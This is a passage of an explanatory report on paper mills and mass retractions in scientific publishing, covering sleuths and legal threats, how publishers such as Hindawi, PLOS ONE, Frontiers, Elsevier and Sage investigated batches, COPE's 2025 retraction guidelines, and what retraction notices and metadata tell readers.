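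For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts* (2025) reports that the prion researcher Adriano Aguzzi used to call PubPeer commenters "lowlifes", but changed his view after the sleuth Elisabeth Bik helped him find more mistakes in his papers. In 2026 an author named Edward Mason produced dozens of manuscripts that questioned sleuths' expertise, independence and finances. Bik's *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (2026) reports that by 23 November the preprint server SSRN had marked all 36 of his preprints there as withdrawn. Bik is one of the people Mason criticised, and a withdrawal does not prove the criticism wrong. Whatever the quality of these manuscripts, it is reasonable to ask who funds sleuths and who checks their work.

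### Legal threats

Fazlul Sarkar, a cancer researcher at Wayne State University in Michigan, brought the best-known lawsuit against PubPeer's users. In 2014 the University of Mississippi withdrew a job offer to Sarkar after anonymous PubPeer commenters pointed out apparent duplications in his images. He sued the commenters for defamation and tried to make PubPeer identify them. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in December 2016 that PubPeer did not have to identify them. An inquiry at Wayne State had meanwhile found that Sarkar had committed misconduct, and journals retracted many of his papers.

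The ruling was a victory for anonymous commenters, but it applies only in Michigan, and the case took two years. Critics who write under their own names don't have that protection. In 2023 Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, sued the three academics behind the blog Data Colada, who had questioned the data in several of her papers. A judge dismissed the defamation claims the following year, but by then the bloggers had needed donations to pay for lawyers. Legal threats can therefore silence critics who would win in court. Publishers also worry about lawsuits, which Bishop gives as one reason they are reluctant to retract papers.

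### Unpaid work and credit

A few volunteers do much of this work. The ten most active commenters with stable names or pseudonyms posted the first comment on 27 percent of the papers in Bishop's sample. The true concentration could be higher, because some people use a new pseudonym for each post. If a few of the most active commenters stopped, publishers would lose a large share of the warnings they now get for free.

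Publishers need little effort to read the warnings that readers post. Bishop estimates that one employee could check a publisher's new PubPeer comments in about 40 minutes a day. Investigating them takes far longer.

Some sleuths receive money. Bik accepts donations, and a Dutch research grant supported Aquarius's study of brain injury. According to For Better Science, a blog post that Sholto David wrote in January 2024 led to a lawsuit over research at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, and he received $2.6 million as a whistleblower. Whistleblower rewards like his depend on the misuse of public money, so they don't help a reader who finds a plagiarised conference paper.

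Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, a retraction notice may name the person who raised the concern if that person agrees. Many sleuths welcome this but care more about getting unreliable papers out of the literature, according to Retraction Watch. COPE did not include sleuths in the group that wrote the guidelines, although its chair expected their feedback afterwards. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, suggested that COPE involve readers experienced in assessing papers and reporting them to journals.

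## How publishers investigate a batch and decide what to retract

Readers can show that two published papers share an image, but usually only the publisher knows who reviewed them, how quickly the reviews came in and which email addresses the authors gave. A publisher can use those records to trace the rest of a batch from one bad paper. The same records are often the main evidence for retracting the batch, so journals now retract papers by the hundred without having shown that the findings are false.

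### From a first signal to a decision

An inquiry usually begins when someone notices something odd about one paper or one special issue. At the *Journal of Testing and Evaluation*, which belongs to the standards body ASTM International, a contractor spotted irregular patterns in the reviews of a special issue. ASTM investigated related issues and retracted 147 articles, then another 19 later, according to Retraction Watch. Sage retracted four dozen papers from the *European Journal of Inflammation* after its staff saw signs of a paper mill in one of them.

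The publisher's research integrity team then looks for papers with the same authors, reviewers, editors, wording or images. COPE's guide *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) advises assessing a first group thoroughly and using the signs found there to identify further papers, which may then need fewer checks. The team can act before it has found every paper. If it finds suspect papers in other publishers' journals, it should warn those publishers in confidence.

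The team still judges each paper individually, but mainly on whether it shares the faults that link the batch. It must first check the authors' email addresses, because the one on file may belong to the paper mill, which would then answer the questions. It then writes to each group of authors separately, explains in general terms why their paper is under investigation, and asks whether any outside person or company helped with the research, the manuscript or the review. COPE advises against telling authors exactly which signs raised suspicion, since mills would learn to avoid them. This makes sense when a mill is reading the letter, but it means an honest author has to answer a suspicion without seeing the evidence.

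The team may also inform the authors' universities. After receiving the replies, or waiting long enough for them, the journal retracts the paper, publishes an expression of concern or clears it. The notices for a batch often have identical wording.

### Why the usual inquiry breaks down

An editor who doubts a single paper normally asks the authors for their data, considers their explanation and refers serious concerns to their university. COPE warns that in paper mill cases these steps can delay an inquiry without resolving it.

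Part of the difficulty is that the evidence appears only when somebody compares papers. In an invented example, one honest paper in 60 gets all its reviews within a day, so a single paper with such quick reviews is not evidence of a problem. But if a guest editor handled 60 papers and 40 of them had such quick reviews, chance is not a serious explanation. An inquiry into any one of the 40 would still find only quick reviews, and at the ordinary rate about one of the 60 papers would have had them anyway, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. The comparison therefore proves that something is wrong with the group, but a little doubt remains about each paper.

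An author's reply can also look convincing on its own. For example, an author might explain that a figure looks familiar because the laboratory uses a common template. If twelve unrelated groups send that explanation in the same words on the same day, one person probably wrote all twelve. COPE therefore suggests comparing the text, timing and origin of the replies.

Raw data are of limited use in investigating a batch. A genuine data file cannot show that the reviewers were real, and journal staff often cannot tell a genuine file from an invented one without the university's help. COPE treats data requests as optional in a batch, to be made only if the answer could change the decision. Asking made more sense at *Bioengineered*, where the doubts were about the data themselves.

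Full inquiries would also take a lot of staff time. If each paper took 20 hours (an invented but modest figure), 500 papers would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. At that rate, the roughly 11,300 papers that Hindawi eventually retracted would have taken more than 130 people a year, and the papers would have stayed in circulation during that time.

### What COPE's 2025 guidelines changed

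COPE's 2019 guidelines already listed compromised peer review as a ground for retraction. Version 3, published on 4 September 2025, gives examples (fake reviewers, use of a paper mill, citation manipulation) and adds further grounds, Retraction Watch reported. Under the new version, a journal should retract a paper if it cannot verify who wrote it or has serious concerns about who is accountable for the research. It should also retract for misrepresentation, which covers fraud by a paper mill, stolen identities, fictitious authors and undisclosed AI use.

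Under the rule on authorship, a publisher can retract a paper if nobody can establish who did the work, without proving that somebody bought a place on the author list.

The rule on AI is less clear. Taken literally, it would cover a researcher who had a chatbot correct the English of a real study and forgot to mention it. Inman's summary in Science Editor gives undisclosed AI as an example of how findings can be misrepresented, which suggests a narrower reading. The binding Code of Conduct that COPE introduced for its members in the summer of 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it has no provision on AI. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that the technology changes too fast and that journals differ in how much AI use they allow.

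Inman also says that a journal may retract a systematic review or meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, if its conclusions depend on content that other journals have since corrected or retracted. A batch of retractions can therefore affect other researchers, who may have done everything right.

Under version 3's section on batches, the retraction notice should state that the paper is one of a group affected by the same manipulation. Chescheir, COPE's chair, acknowledged that a mass retraction can affect authors who had no part in the fraud. Editors should now offer those authors a new review before the notice appears.

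Under COPE's guidelines, the editor makes the final decision on whether to retract, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. Publishers may help to investigate, recommend an outcome and co-sign the notice. The rule is meant to keep commercial interests out of the decision. Version 3 of the guidelines emphasises this more than the previous version did, but batches have made the rule harder to follow. In a review ring the editors may be suspects, so the exception for compromised editors is likely to cover many batches. Even an honest editor cannot see what the reviewers are doing at other journals.

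Editors also don't have to wait for a university before retracting a paper. The rule, which Ridgway quotes in The Scholarly Kitchen, is that editors should alert the authors' institutions as early as possible but should go ahead with a retraction if they are confident that the article is unreliable. Editors judge the paper and leave it to the institution to judge whether anyone meant to deceive. Not waiting mostly saves time with a single paper, but it is almost the only way to finish a batch with authors at hundreds of universities, some of which will never reply.

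### Deadlines and expressions of concern

Andrew Grey, the Auckland sleuth, welcomed the reduced reliance on universities but thought editors should be told more plainly that they can usually act alone. He also called the advice on timing "too vague". He told Retraction Watch that journals should publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, but that it can now take many months. Chescheir replied that COPE had set no time limit because the time needed to reach a decision varies so widely, and that its new guidance on expressions of concern covers the need to warn readers earlier.

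Her reply is a good reason not to set a deadline for investigations, but it doesn't answer Grey, who was complaining about the wait after the decision, when little remains except to publish a short text. COPE could set a limit for that stage without rushing investigations. Journals might not keep to it, since COPE, as Ridgway says, is not a regulator.

Inman's criteria for publishing an expression of concern cover long inquiries and inconclusive evidence. They also include cases where a university declines to investigate, authors cannot immediately supply what the journal asks for, or data that were available at publication no longer are. Elsevier's editors may also publish one if they believe an investigation would not be fair or conclusive, according to the company's guide *Retractions in scientific publishing*.

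Such warnings often aren't temporary. Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) complained that they can stay up indefinitely and leave researchers unsure what to make of a paper. The 2025 guidance still allows them to stay up indefinitely. Even so, an expression of concern suits the early stages of a batch inquiry well. It reaches readers years before the final decision, and if a paper turns out to be honest, the journal can lift the warning, which will have done far less damage than a retraction.

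### *PLOS ONE*

In March 2022 an editor at *PLOS ONE* noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 agriculture manuscripts in ten months. He told the journal's ethics team, which compared author lists with the editors who had handled the papers and kept finding the same names. Within a month the team's list had grown from 50 papers to more than 300 submissions since 2020, about 100 of them already published, according to Retraction Watch.

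Many of the authors had asked for a particular editor. One editor was named in a quarter of the submissions and handled more than 30. Editors had not disclosed that they had recently published with the authors or worked at the same institution, and they had invited reviewers who also had undisclosed ties. About three-quarters of the editors involved had joined the board since 2020, when the submissions began.

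The case rested on a pattern in who had handled which papers. There were no duplicated images or copied passages. "We're not talking about the content of the articles at all," said Renee Hoch, who managed the ethics team. She said the problem might not look severe in one or two articles but was very concerning in a group of 100 or 300.

The submissions had more than 1,700 authors. Forty-one authors and editors had each been involved in ten or more submissions. About 75 percent of the authors appeared on only one, and Hoch thought they were probably not mainly responsible.

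The journal retracted the first 20 papers in August 2022 and planned to deal with the rest in batches about every two weeks. Three corresponding authors who answered Retraction Watch all objected. One wrote that the journal had assigned the editor and that nobody on his team had ever published with that person. Another said he had suggested two different editors and got neither. These statements could be true even if PLOS was right about the network, because a corrupt editor can choose a paper's reviewers without the authors knowing. But PLOS did not publish the records for each paper, so outsiders cannot tell which authors were telling the truth.

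A reader commenting on the article asked whether anyone had independently re-reviewed the papers and found them flawed. The same question applies to every batch retracted only because of problems with the process.

### Hindawi

Hindawi began its inquiry in April 2022, a month after *PLOS ONE*, when a chief editor raised concerns about papers in one special issue. The research integrity team checked the rest of the journal and found a set of reviewers who behaved strangely. It then searched for the same people in Hindawi's other journals. The signs of this behavior were reviews with duplicated text, a few people who wrote a great many reviews, reviews that arrived extremely fast, and misuse of the databases publishers use to vet reviewers, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022).

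By August the investigators included data analysts and lawyers from Hindawi and its owner, Wiley. They listed compromised reviewers and editors and mapped the links between them. On 6 September they began to assess published articles. Later that month Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals, based on "reviewer activity alone". It also banned the people it had identified and held back manuscripts they had handled.

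These 511 were a small part of the problem. On 14 October Hindawi stopped publishing special issues and began reassessing every special-issue manuscript in the queue. It still had thousands of published papers to deal with, and worked out a procedure for them between January and March 2023. *Tackling publication manipulation at scale*, a Hindawi white paper by five Wiley employees, described the procedure in December 2023.

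The assessors looked for six kinds of evidence:

- a topic outside the scope of the journal or special issue
- discrepancies in the description of the research
- discrepancies between the research and the data said to be available
- inappropriate citations
- incoherent, meaningless or irrelevant content
- compromised or manipulated peer review

Outside contractors supplied assessors who had doctorates, and Hindawi's staff trained them and checked their work. At least two people assessed each paper using a questionnaire, and a third could settle disagreements. Software checked for fabricated content, plagiarised reviews and suspicious turnaround times. The team also used a long list of papers criticised on PubPeer, compiled by David Bimler, a retired psychologist who works as a sleuth under the name Smut Clyde. A program combined all the answers into one score, and Hindawi retracted every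 paper whose score reached a threshold.

Two assessors and a fixed threshold protect against one person's whim. However, the white paper doesn't give the threshold or the weight of each item, and since a retraction could rest on "one or more" of the six, it is unclear how much a few irrelevant citations counted. It also doesn't report how often the assessors disagreed or how many honest papers the procedure caught by mistake. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023 without publishing tested error rates, although Scancar and colleagues published them for a screen that only flags papers.

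The publisher also decided what to retract. Hindawi argued that only a publisher has the staff and data to investigate many journals at once. That is a fair argument for having the publisher investigate, but a weaker one for letting it decide, which fits poorly with COPE's later insistence that the editor have the final say.

Retraction Watch reported that Hindawi retractions passed 10,000 between late 2022 and early 2024, and the total later reached about 11,300. Wiley estimated that it lost $35–40 million in revenue in one financial year, and it dropped the Hindawi name, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). The estimated loss was about an eighth of the roughly $300 million Wiley had paid for Hindawi in January 2021.

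jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a critical blog series, calls the affair "the biggest failure of scientific governance in human history". The superlative is hard to test, but the complaint behind it is specific: fraud in special issues was well known and had hit other publishers, yet Wiley's staff took 20 months to notice. Hindawi's own account puts the first inquiry four months earlier, which still leaves more than a year in which Wiley owned the journals and kept publishing. Readers of Retraction Watch raised another grievance. One quoted Hindawi's policy of never refunding publication fees, so an honest author caught up in the retractions would lose both the paper and the money.

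Other readers gave Hindawi credit, since sleuths have no access to a publisher's reviewer records. Hindawi's methods have also influenced other publishers. COPE's 2023 guide has three main authors, including Hoch of PLOS and Jigisha Patel, a consultant who advised Hindawi on its procedure. Patel and Michael Streeter, a co-author of the white paper, also worked on COPE's version 3. Their experience probably made the rules more practical, but it also means that COPE's guidance is not independent support for a publisher that cites it to defend such methods.

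### Frontiers

Frontiers names the reviewers on every article it publishes. A reader who saw the names on one paper told the publisher that a reviewer seemed to have an undisclosed conflict of interest. Frontiers then checked the authors' earlier submissions, publications and co-authors, and found a network of about 35 authors who appeared to be colluding. In July 2025 it announced the retraction of 122 articles, according to its statement *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025).

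The articles came from five journals, with 53 in *Frontiers in Psychology* and 62 in two journals on energy and the environment. Most dated from 2022, when Frontiers had no check on whether reviewers and editors had declared their conflicts of interest truthfully. It has since added such a check to its screening software.

The investigators also counted more than 4,000 articles linked to the network at seven other publishers, over 30 for each one that Frontiers retracted. Frontiers said these articles "would justify further scrutiny", which does not mean they are all fraudulent. It could find the authors' names in other journals but could not see who had reviewed the papers there. Only the seven publishers can check that, and Frontiers offered to share its method with those that asked.

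Some commenters objected that in a small field nearly every competent reviewer has written something with one of the authors. A ban on all past co-authors would leave some specialities without reviewers. But the context of a past collaboration matters, as one of the retracted papers shows. A PubPeer user pointed out that its reviewer had once published with an author, which might be innocent. According to Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles*, the same reviewer was also an editor of the collection in which the paper appeared, and had handled several other papers that Frontiers retracted.

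Frontiers acknowledges in its notices that it could not determine from its investigation whether all the authors, editors and reviewers knew of the misconduct.

### Elsevier's reviews of 2026

On 23 April 2025, the sleuth Mu Yang reported 80 papers in *Ceramics International* to Elsevier in an email that Bimler co-signed. One of the journal's two editors-in-chief replied within four days and said he had asked Elsevier for a meeting. The first retractions came in July 2026, nearly 15 months after the email, and 43 of the 56 notices mention comments on PubPeer, according to Retraction Watch.

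An outside expert acting as an independent adviser on publishing ethics requested most of these retractions, rather than the editors. This arrangement fits COPE's exception for editors who are compromised or have a conflict of interest. It has some merit even when the editors are honest, because few people want to rule that they accepted dozens of bad papers. But the adviser may not be independent of Elsevier, which has its own interest in how many papers the journal retracts and how fast.

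Seven of the journal's retractions were of corrections, on the ground that it had already retracted the articles they corrected. In six of those cases, it had not yet done so. Elsevier said the missing retractions would follow within days.

Not all the papers seem to have come from mills, as a batch like this includes whatever a lax journal let through. Fifteen notices cited changes to the author list during review, a possible sign of purchased authorship, but Bimler thought some of the articles looked like their authors' own work.

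The same may be true of *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy*, another Elsevier journal, which retracted 136 papers in 2026 after a "comprehensive review" by the company's integrity team. Of the notices, 71 cite problems with images and 48 cite problems with references. Several raise the possibility of systematic manipulation, but Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the papers are connected or come from one investigation. An audit like this is slower than following a network, but it usually identifies a fault in each paper that its authors can answer.

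| Inquiry | First signal | First retractions | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* | An editor, March 2022 | August 2022 | About 100 under investigation |
| Hindawi | A chief editor, April 2022 | Autumn 2022 | About 11,300 retracted |
| Frontiers | A reader | July 2025 | 122 retracted |
| *Ceramics International* | Sleuths, April 2025 | July 2026 | 56 retracted by August 2026 |

Retractions came within about half a year in the two inquiries that began when an editor raised concerns, while sleuths waited more than twice as long. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the faults differed.

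### Retraction without proof that the findings are false

Many batch retractions depend on the argument that a journal may retract a paper because of how it was reviewed, whether or not its findings are correct.

Readers take publication in a peer-reviewed journal as an assurance that independent experts have read the paper and that an editor relied on their advice. If the experts were fake, the assurance is false even if the experiments were real, and retraction withdraws it. BioMed Central reasoned this way in 2015 when it retracted 43 papers because, as Grant reported in *Mass Retraction*, their review had been "inappropriately influenced and compromised". In its 2023 guide, COPE likewise advises editors to ask how far they can still stand by the papers, and accepts that patterns of behaviour can destroy trust in them without a "smoking gun".

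A rigged review is also some evidence that the research is unsound, because people with sound work have less reason to cheat. They may still have some reason, since Hindawi's white paper describes mills that sell honest researchers a faster route to publication. If the authors didn't know about the rigging, it is only weak evidence about their research, because they didn't choose to cheat.

Medical editors have long accepted something similar for individuals. Under *Scientific Misconduct*, part of the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), if an author has published a fraudulent paper, nobody may assume that the author's earlier work is valid. An editor can ask the author's institution to vouch for that work, or can retract it. The burden of proof shifts to the author's side because of the author's own fraud, whereas in a batch an author may carry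 the same burden because of what a guest editor did.

The main objection to retracting a paper only because its publication process was manipulated comes from COPE's own principle that retraction exists to correct unreliable content. If the findings are sound, there is nothing to correct. The 2023 guide classifies manipulation of the publication process as misconduct and anything published through it as unethical research, which is a separate ground for retraction. This allows the retraction under the rules but doesn't answer the objection, because withdrawing a correct study of a treatment doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the treatment works.

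Genuine peer review may also provide less assurance than this argument requires. Reviewers seldom see the raw data, and researchers read unreviewed preprints every day. A journal could mark the paper as unreviewed and let readers judge it, but employers and indexes would probably still count it as a publication, so a paper mill's customers would keep what they had paid for.

Retracting a whole cluster of papers can harm many honest authors even when the publisher is nearly always right. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a publisher finds a cluster of 500 papers, of which 475, or 95 percent, are compromised and 25 are honest. If each paper has five authors and the publisher retracts them all, 125 people lose a paper through no fault of their own. If the publisher leaves the cluster alone to protect them, 475 compromised papers stay in the literature. Some of those 475 may also be real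 studies by people who didn't know that their reviewers were fake, as Hoch suspected of most of the authors at *PLOS ONE*.

The argument for retraction is convincing when the publisher has evidence about the paper's own review, such as a reviewer who did not exist or a report copied from another review. Nobody independent vouched for that paper, even if its authors are innocent. The argument is much less convincing when the only evidence against a paper is the special issue it appeared in. Hindawi made roughly this distinction, planning issue-wide expressions of concern for papers in suspect special issues that it had not examined or had no specific evidence against.

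### Re-review, appeals and legal risk

COPE now recommends a new review for authors who were not involved. Such a review would restore the missing assurance, but the first difficulty is identifying those authors. Frontiers could not tell who was involved, and a publisher in that position has to offer a new review to everyone or guess.

Offering everyone a new review has its own risk, because the new reviewers will see no more than honest reviewers usually do, and a well-made fake can pass. In the invented cluster, suppose that all 25 honest papers go through the new review, along with 100 of the compromised ones, whose authors have little to lose. If the reviewers approve 20 of the honest papers and 30 of the others, 50 papers survive, most of them compromised. The offer still helps, because 375 papers drop out, leaving only 125 for the publisher to examine. With that number, it is realistic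 to ask for raw data and talk to their authors. If those checks cut the wrongly approved papers from 30 to five, 25 papers survive, and 20 of them are honest.

Re-reviewing Hindawi's batch of 11,300 papers with two reviewers each would have required 22,600 reports from volunteers, whom journals already struggle to recruit. A publisher could reduce the load by re-reviewing only papers whose authors apply, without charging them a second fee.

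An appeal after the decision is harder for the author. One of the *PLOS ONE* authors told Retraction Watch that he would appeal, but it is unclear what he could have submitted. Authors at most journals never learn who reviewed their paper, so they cannot show that the reviewers were genuine, and the publisher does not disclose the signs that link the papers in the batch. Authors at Frontiers are slightly better off because they can see the reviewers' names. COPE's 2023 guide has no section on appeals or on reinstating a paper. Hindawi's white paper, written after thousands of retractions, describes no appeal procedure and gives no figure for restored papers.

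A journal can reinstate a retracted paper by publishing a further notice that cancels the retraction, but this comes late for an author whose employer has already seen the first notice. Another reader of Retraction Watch proposed letting innocent authors resubmit their papers without stigma. That would avoid a dispute about what happened, provided the next editor believes the authors' account.

Authors whose careers are at risk may threaten legal action. COPE advises publishers to find out how large the legal risk is before giving in, and how to reduce it without abandoning their decision. It helps to have a published policy of retracting papers when the journal's own investigation supports a suspicion of manipulation, and clear records of how the journal decided. COPE also warns against blaming individuals unless a university's findings support it.

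This caution is one reason publishers prefer to retract for loss of confidence. Saying that they can no longer vouch for an article is easier to defend in court than saying that its authors bought it, and is fairer to innocent authors. A publisher that wants to make the stronger claim needs the university's findings, but Ridgway points out that US law limits what a university may share and what the journal may print.

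## What retraction notices say and leave out

When a publisher retracts a batch of papers, readers see a notice, often a single paragraph that the publisher repeats word for word for hundreds of papers. They never see the reviewer records and emails that the publisher relied on. Few batch notices are specific enough for a doctor to learn whether the patients in a study existed, or for a university to learn whether its employee cheated.

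### The parts of a notice

A notice should at least identify the paper, name whoever is retracting it and give a reason. COPE asked for all of this in its 2019 guidelines, and for notices to be prompt, free to read, linked to the paper and "objective, factual" in tone. ICMJE also asks for a complete citation of the article. Under COPE's 2025 version, editors should also mention any relevant outside investigation, according to Retraction Watch.

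The *Retraction note* for a paper on storing medical data in the cloud, from the *International Journal of Fuzzy Systems*, is fairly typical. After an investigation, the editor-in-chief "no longer has confidence in the results and conclusions". One author had not responded to the journal, and the publisher could not contact the other five. Their silence does not necessarily indicate guilt, because they may have changed jobs, or a paper mill may have supplied email addresses that they never controlled.

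It also matters who retracts the paper. Wiley's *Retraction* of a paper on smart homes records an agreement between the company and the journal's editor-in-chief, whom it names. In an Emerald journal's *Retraction notice* (2024), the publishers "wish to retract" the article. COPE wants the editor to decide, so when a notice mentions only the publisher, a reader may reasonably wonder whether the editor disagreed, had left or was under suspicion.

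Publishers often leave the evidence out of retraction notices. Most of the notices from *Ceramics International* are better in this respect because they refer to comments on PubPeer, where readers can read and judge the criticism.

Publishers also used to leave the people who found the faults out of retraction notices. In 2021 IOS Press retracted 48 papers from the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* without mentioning the sleuths who had posted about them on PubPeer. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts nearly 80 articles over three days* (2021), Cabanac complained that readers could not learn from the notice how the errors were found. His complaint was about more than credit, because readers who know how a fault was found can look for it in other papers.

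When a journal retracts a batch of papers, COPE now wants each notice to "clearly state" that the journal has found systematic, coordinated and widespread manipulation of the publication process, and that the article is one of a group affected by it. Elsevier used almost the same words in 2026 for the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, reporting "widespread manipulation of the peer-review process", as Retraction Watch noted. Readers learn that other papers were affected too, but not how, because the wording fits both a ring of fake reviewers and a corrupt guest editor. It may become another stock phrase unless editors add what happened.

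### Titles, links, watermarks and metadata

A retraction notice only helps readers who see it. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) covers how to make a retraction visible once others have decided on it. Bakker (2025), one of the working group's chairs, wrote in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that about 5 percent of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

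NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title. The colon is essential, because without it readers could mistake the label for part of the title. If the paper is in another language, the label should appear in both English and that language. The publisher should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page and repeat it in a running header, so that saved copies carry the warning.

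The notice is a separate publication with its own web address and, where the publisher uses them, its own DOI (the permanent identifier of a scholarly work). The notice and the paper should link to each other, with the paper's link ideally at the top of the page. NISO also recommends that both links go online at the same time.

Many people find papers through a library catalogue or an index, which displays each paper's metadata, a structured record of its title, authors, dates and identifiers. When a publisher retracts a paper, it therefore has to send out a new record. NISO also asks publishers to consider telling preprint servers, funders, the authors' institutions and whoever raised the concern.

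NISO lists 20 metadata fields for a notice and treats eight of them as essential. It only recommends including the reason for the retraction and the name of whoever wrote the notice. The working group made the reason optional because the law may restrict what a publisher can reveal, but this means that a record can meet NISO's minimum without explaining why the paper was retracted. NISO warns that people and machines may assume a concern did not exist if its tag is missing.

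NISO's worked example is a retracted paper that combined rainfall in the mountains with athletes' recovery from fatigue, and even its record contains an error. In the metadata registered with Crossref, the title begins with "RETRACTED:", but the field for the type of change reads "Correction". Software that relies on that field alone would treat the paper as corrected.

Publishers mark expressions of concern less clearly than retractions. They generally do not watermark the PDF or change the title, so someone who saved a copy may see no sign that the paper is in doubt. Inquiries into large batches can last years, and many readers will use such copies in the meantime.

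NISO prefers a separate notice for each paper but accepts a shared one for papers retracted over the same event, because it helps readers recognise the group. If a notice covers more than three papers, its title should give their number and the reason, and the notice should still link to every paper. Sage and IOS Press have used shared notices for the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*. On the page of a retracted paper by Zhong, Zou and Zhong (2024), for instance, one sentence about the retraction and a link to the notice replace the abstract. Readers who follow such a link find a general explanation and have to apply it to the individual paper themselves.

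### How to read the stock phrases

"Third-party involvement" means that somebody other than the authors, editors and reviewers took part in preparing, submitting or reviewing the manuscript. In a batch notice, it is usually a polite term for a paper mill, though its literal meaning also covers a translator or statistician the authors failed to mention. Publishers tend to refer to "indicators" of such involvement, meaning signs that fall short of proof.

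For some of the 209 papers in one batch from an engineering education journal, Sage said the corresponding authors "were unable to provide a satisfactory explanation", according to Retraction Watch. This detail is useful because it shows readers that Sage asked for an explanation.

Reasons relating to third parties are now among the most common given for retraction. Oppenlaender grouped the Retraction Watch Database's reason codes into broader categories and found that 36 percent of 46,087 retractions at ten publishers fell into a category for third parties. The share was 90 percent at Hindawi and 96 percent at IOS Press. The category is broad, so not necessarily all of these papers came from paper mills.

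"Loss of confidence" describes what the editor or publisher thinks of the paper. The cause can be invented data or a reviewer who hid a friendship with the author. In the notices for its 122 papers, Frontiers wrote that someone had undermined the integrity of the peer review, "resulting in the loss of confidence in the article's findings", as Retraction Watch reported. Emerald likewise wrote, in two sentences of its notice, that the peer review was compromised and that the findings "cannot be relied upon".

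That step is sound if "cannot be relied upon" means that no independent expert has vouched for the findings, but many readers will take it to mean that the findings are wrong. Wiley was more exact in its notice for the smart homes paper. It said the journal had accepted the paper "solely on the basis of a compromised peer review process", which leaves open whether the smart home worked.

Loose wording in the notices probably affects the statistics too. The most common reason for retraction in Oppenlaender's data is a problem with the results or conclusions, which the database records for 39 percent of all retractions and 92 percent of Hindawi's. Hindawi checked the papers' content, but in its notices it cited a loss of confidence in the content without reporting which results were false. An analyst who sees only the database's reason codes could easily conclude that Hindawi had disproved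 the findings of about nine in ten of its retracted papers.

Another common wording is "one or more of the following", then a list. A five-item list allows 31 possible combinations, and a six-item list like Hindawi's allows 63. A reader can't tell which combination applies to a given paper.

### Sage's notices for one journal

The retractions at the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* show how much the wording of a notice matters. Sage acquired the journal when it bought IOS Press in November 2023. Over the next year and a half, Sage retracted 1,561 of the journal's papers, a record for a single journal. It did so in three batches and gave a different explanation for each.

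In August 2024 Sage retracted 467 papers because of "inadequate" peer review, writing that "we have no evidence to suggest authors were involved", according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts more than 450 papers from journal it acquired last year* (2024). Reza Langari, editor-in-chief for 21 years, had resigned in June over the investigation. He presumed that the papers had gone through short or limited reviews. He called the retractions "a rather drastic measure", though he appreciated that the notice did not unduly blame him, the board or the authors. Since even Langari had to guess at the reason, other readers had little chance of working it out.

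The next notice, in January 2025, covered 416 papers and was much more damning. It cited incoherent text, tortured phrases and "unverifiable authors and reviewers", according to Retraction Watch's *Sage journal retracts another 400 papers* (2025). The difference matters to a university investigating one of its researchers, because the August notice included a sentence that largely cleared the authors, whereas the January notice left authors unsure whether Sage believed they were real people.

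In April 2025 Sage retracted a last batch of 678 papers after detecting "one or more" of five indicators, which Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* quotes in full:

- manipulated or irrelevant citations
- incoherent text and tortured phrases
- possible unauthorised third-party involvement in the submission
- evidence suggesting that authors and reviewers colluded
- citations of papers that journals have since retracted for similar reasons

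A commenter on the article, apparently one of the authors, objected to the last of these. The commenter wrote that one paper had cited another that was in good standing at the time and was retracted 11 months later. Authors can't foresee a retraction, so a single citation of this kind isn't evidence of wrongdoing. A reference list full of papers that were later retracted is more suspicious, because paper mills sell citations to their customers' work. Sage may have had good evidence against the paper in question, but neither the author nor anyone else can tell from a "one or more" notice.

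Cengiz Kahraman of Istanbul Technical University, an author of 20 of the 678 papers, told Retraction Watch that Sage had retracted them "without any reason and evidence", and said he suspected the publisher had relied on AI software. The notice contains nothing specific that could refute him or that he could answer.

Sage did improve on IOS Press's 2021 notice in one way, by crediting outsiders in all three of its own notices. In August and April it thanked PubPeer's anonymous volunteers, and in January and April it credited the Problematic Paper Screener detector that flags citations of retracted work.

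Sage said in April 2025 that the investigation had concluded, but in July 2026 it retracted 43 more of the journal's papers, some of them from a conference in Türkiye. This time it reported indicators of third-party involvement and "attempts to manipulate the peer-review process", according to Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026). It is unclear from the word "attempts" whether the manipulation succeeded. Three weeks later Sage retracted 34 papers from another former IOS Press journal, again for suspected third-party involvement, problems with peer review and citations, and tortured phrases.

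### What readers learn from each publisher

The table compares the main reasons publishers gave for retracting large batches of papers. Several batches had more than one version of the notice, so the reasons given for an individual paper may differ from those listed.

| Batch | The data | The review | The authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers, 2025 | No specific fault | Someone undermined its integrity | Frontiers could not tell who was involved |
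| *PLOS ONE*, from 2022 | No specific fault | Concerns about review and competing interests | Concerns about authorship |
| Hindawi, 2023 | Possibly at odds with the research described | Possibly manipulated | Hindawi had not investigated whether they knew |
| Sage, August 2024 | No specific fault | "Inadequate" | No evidence of involvement |
| Sage, April 2025 | No specific fault | Possible collusion | Possible collusion with reviewers |
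| Elsevier, *Science of the Total Environment*, 2026 | Not the main concern | In at least 50 cases, the editor had collaborated with the authors | Often, suspicious changes to the author list |
| Elsevier, *Ceramics International*, 2026 | Overlapping images or other doubts, often with a reference to PubPeer | Not the main concern | Sometimes, suspicious changes to the author list |
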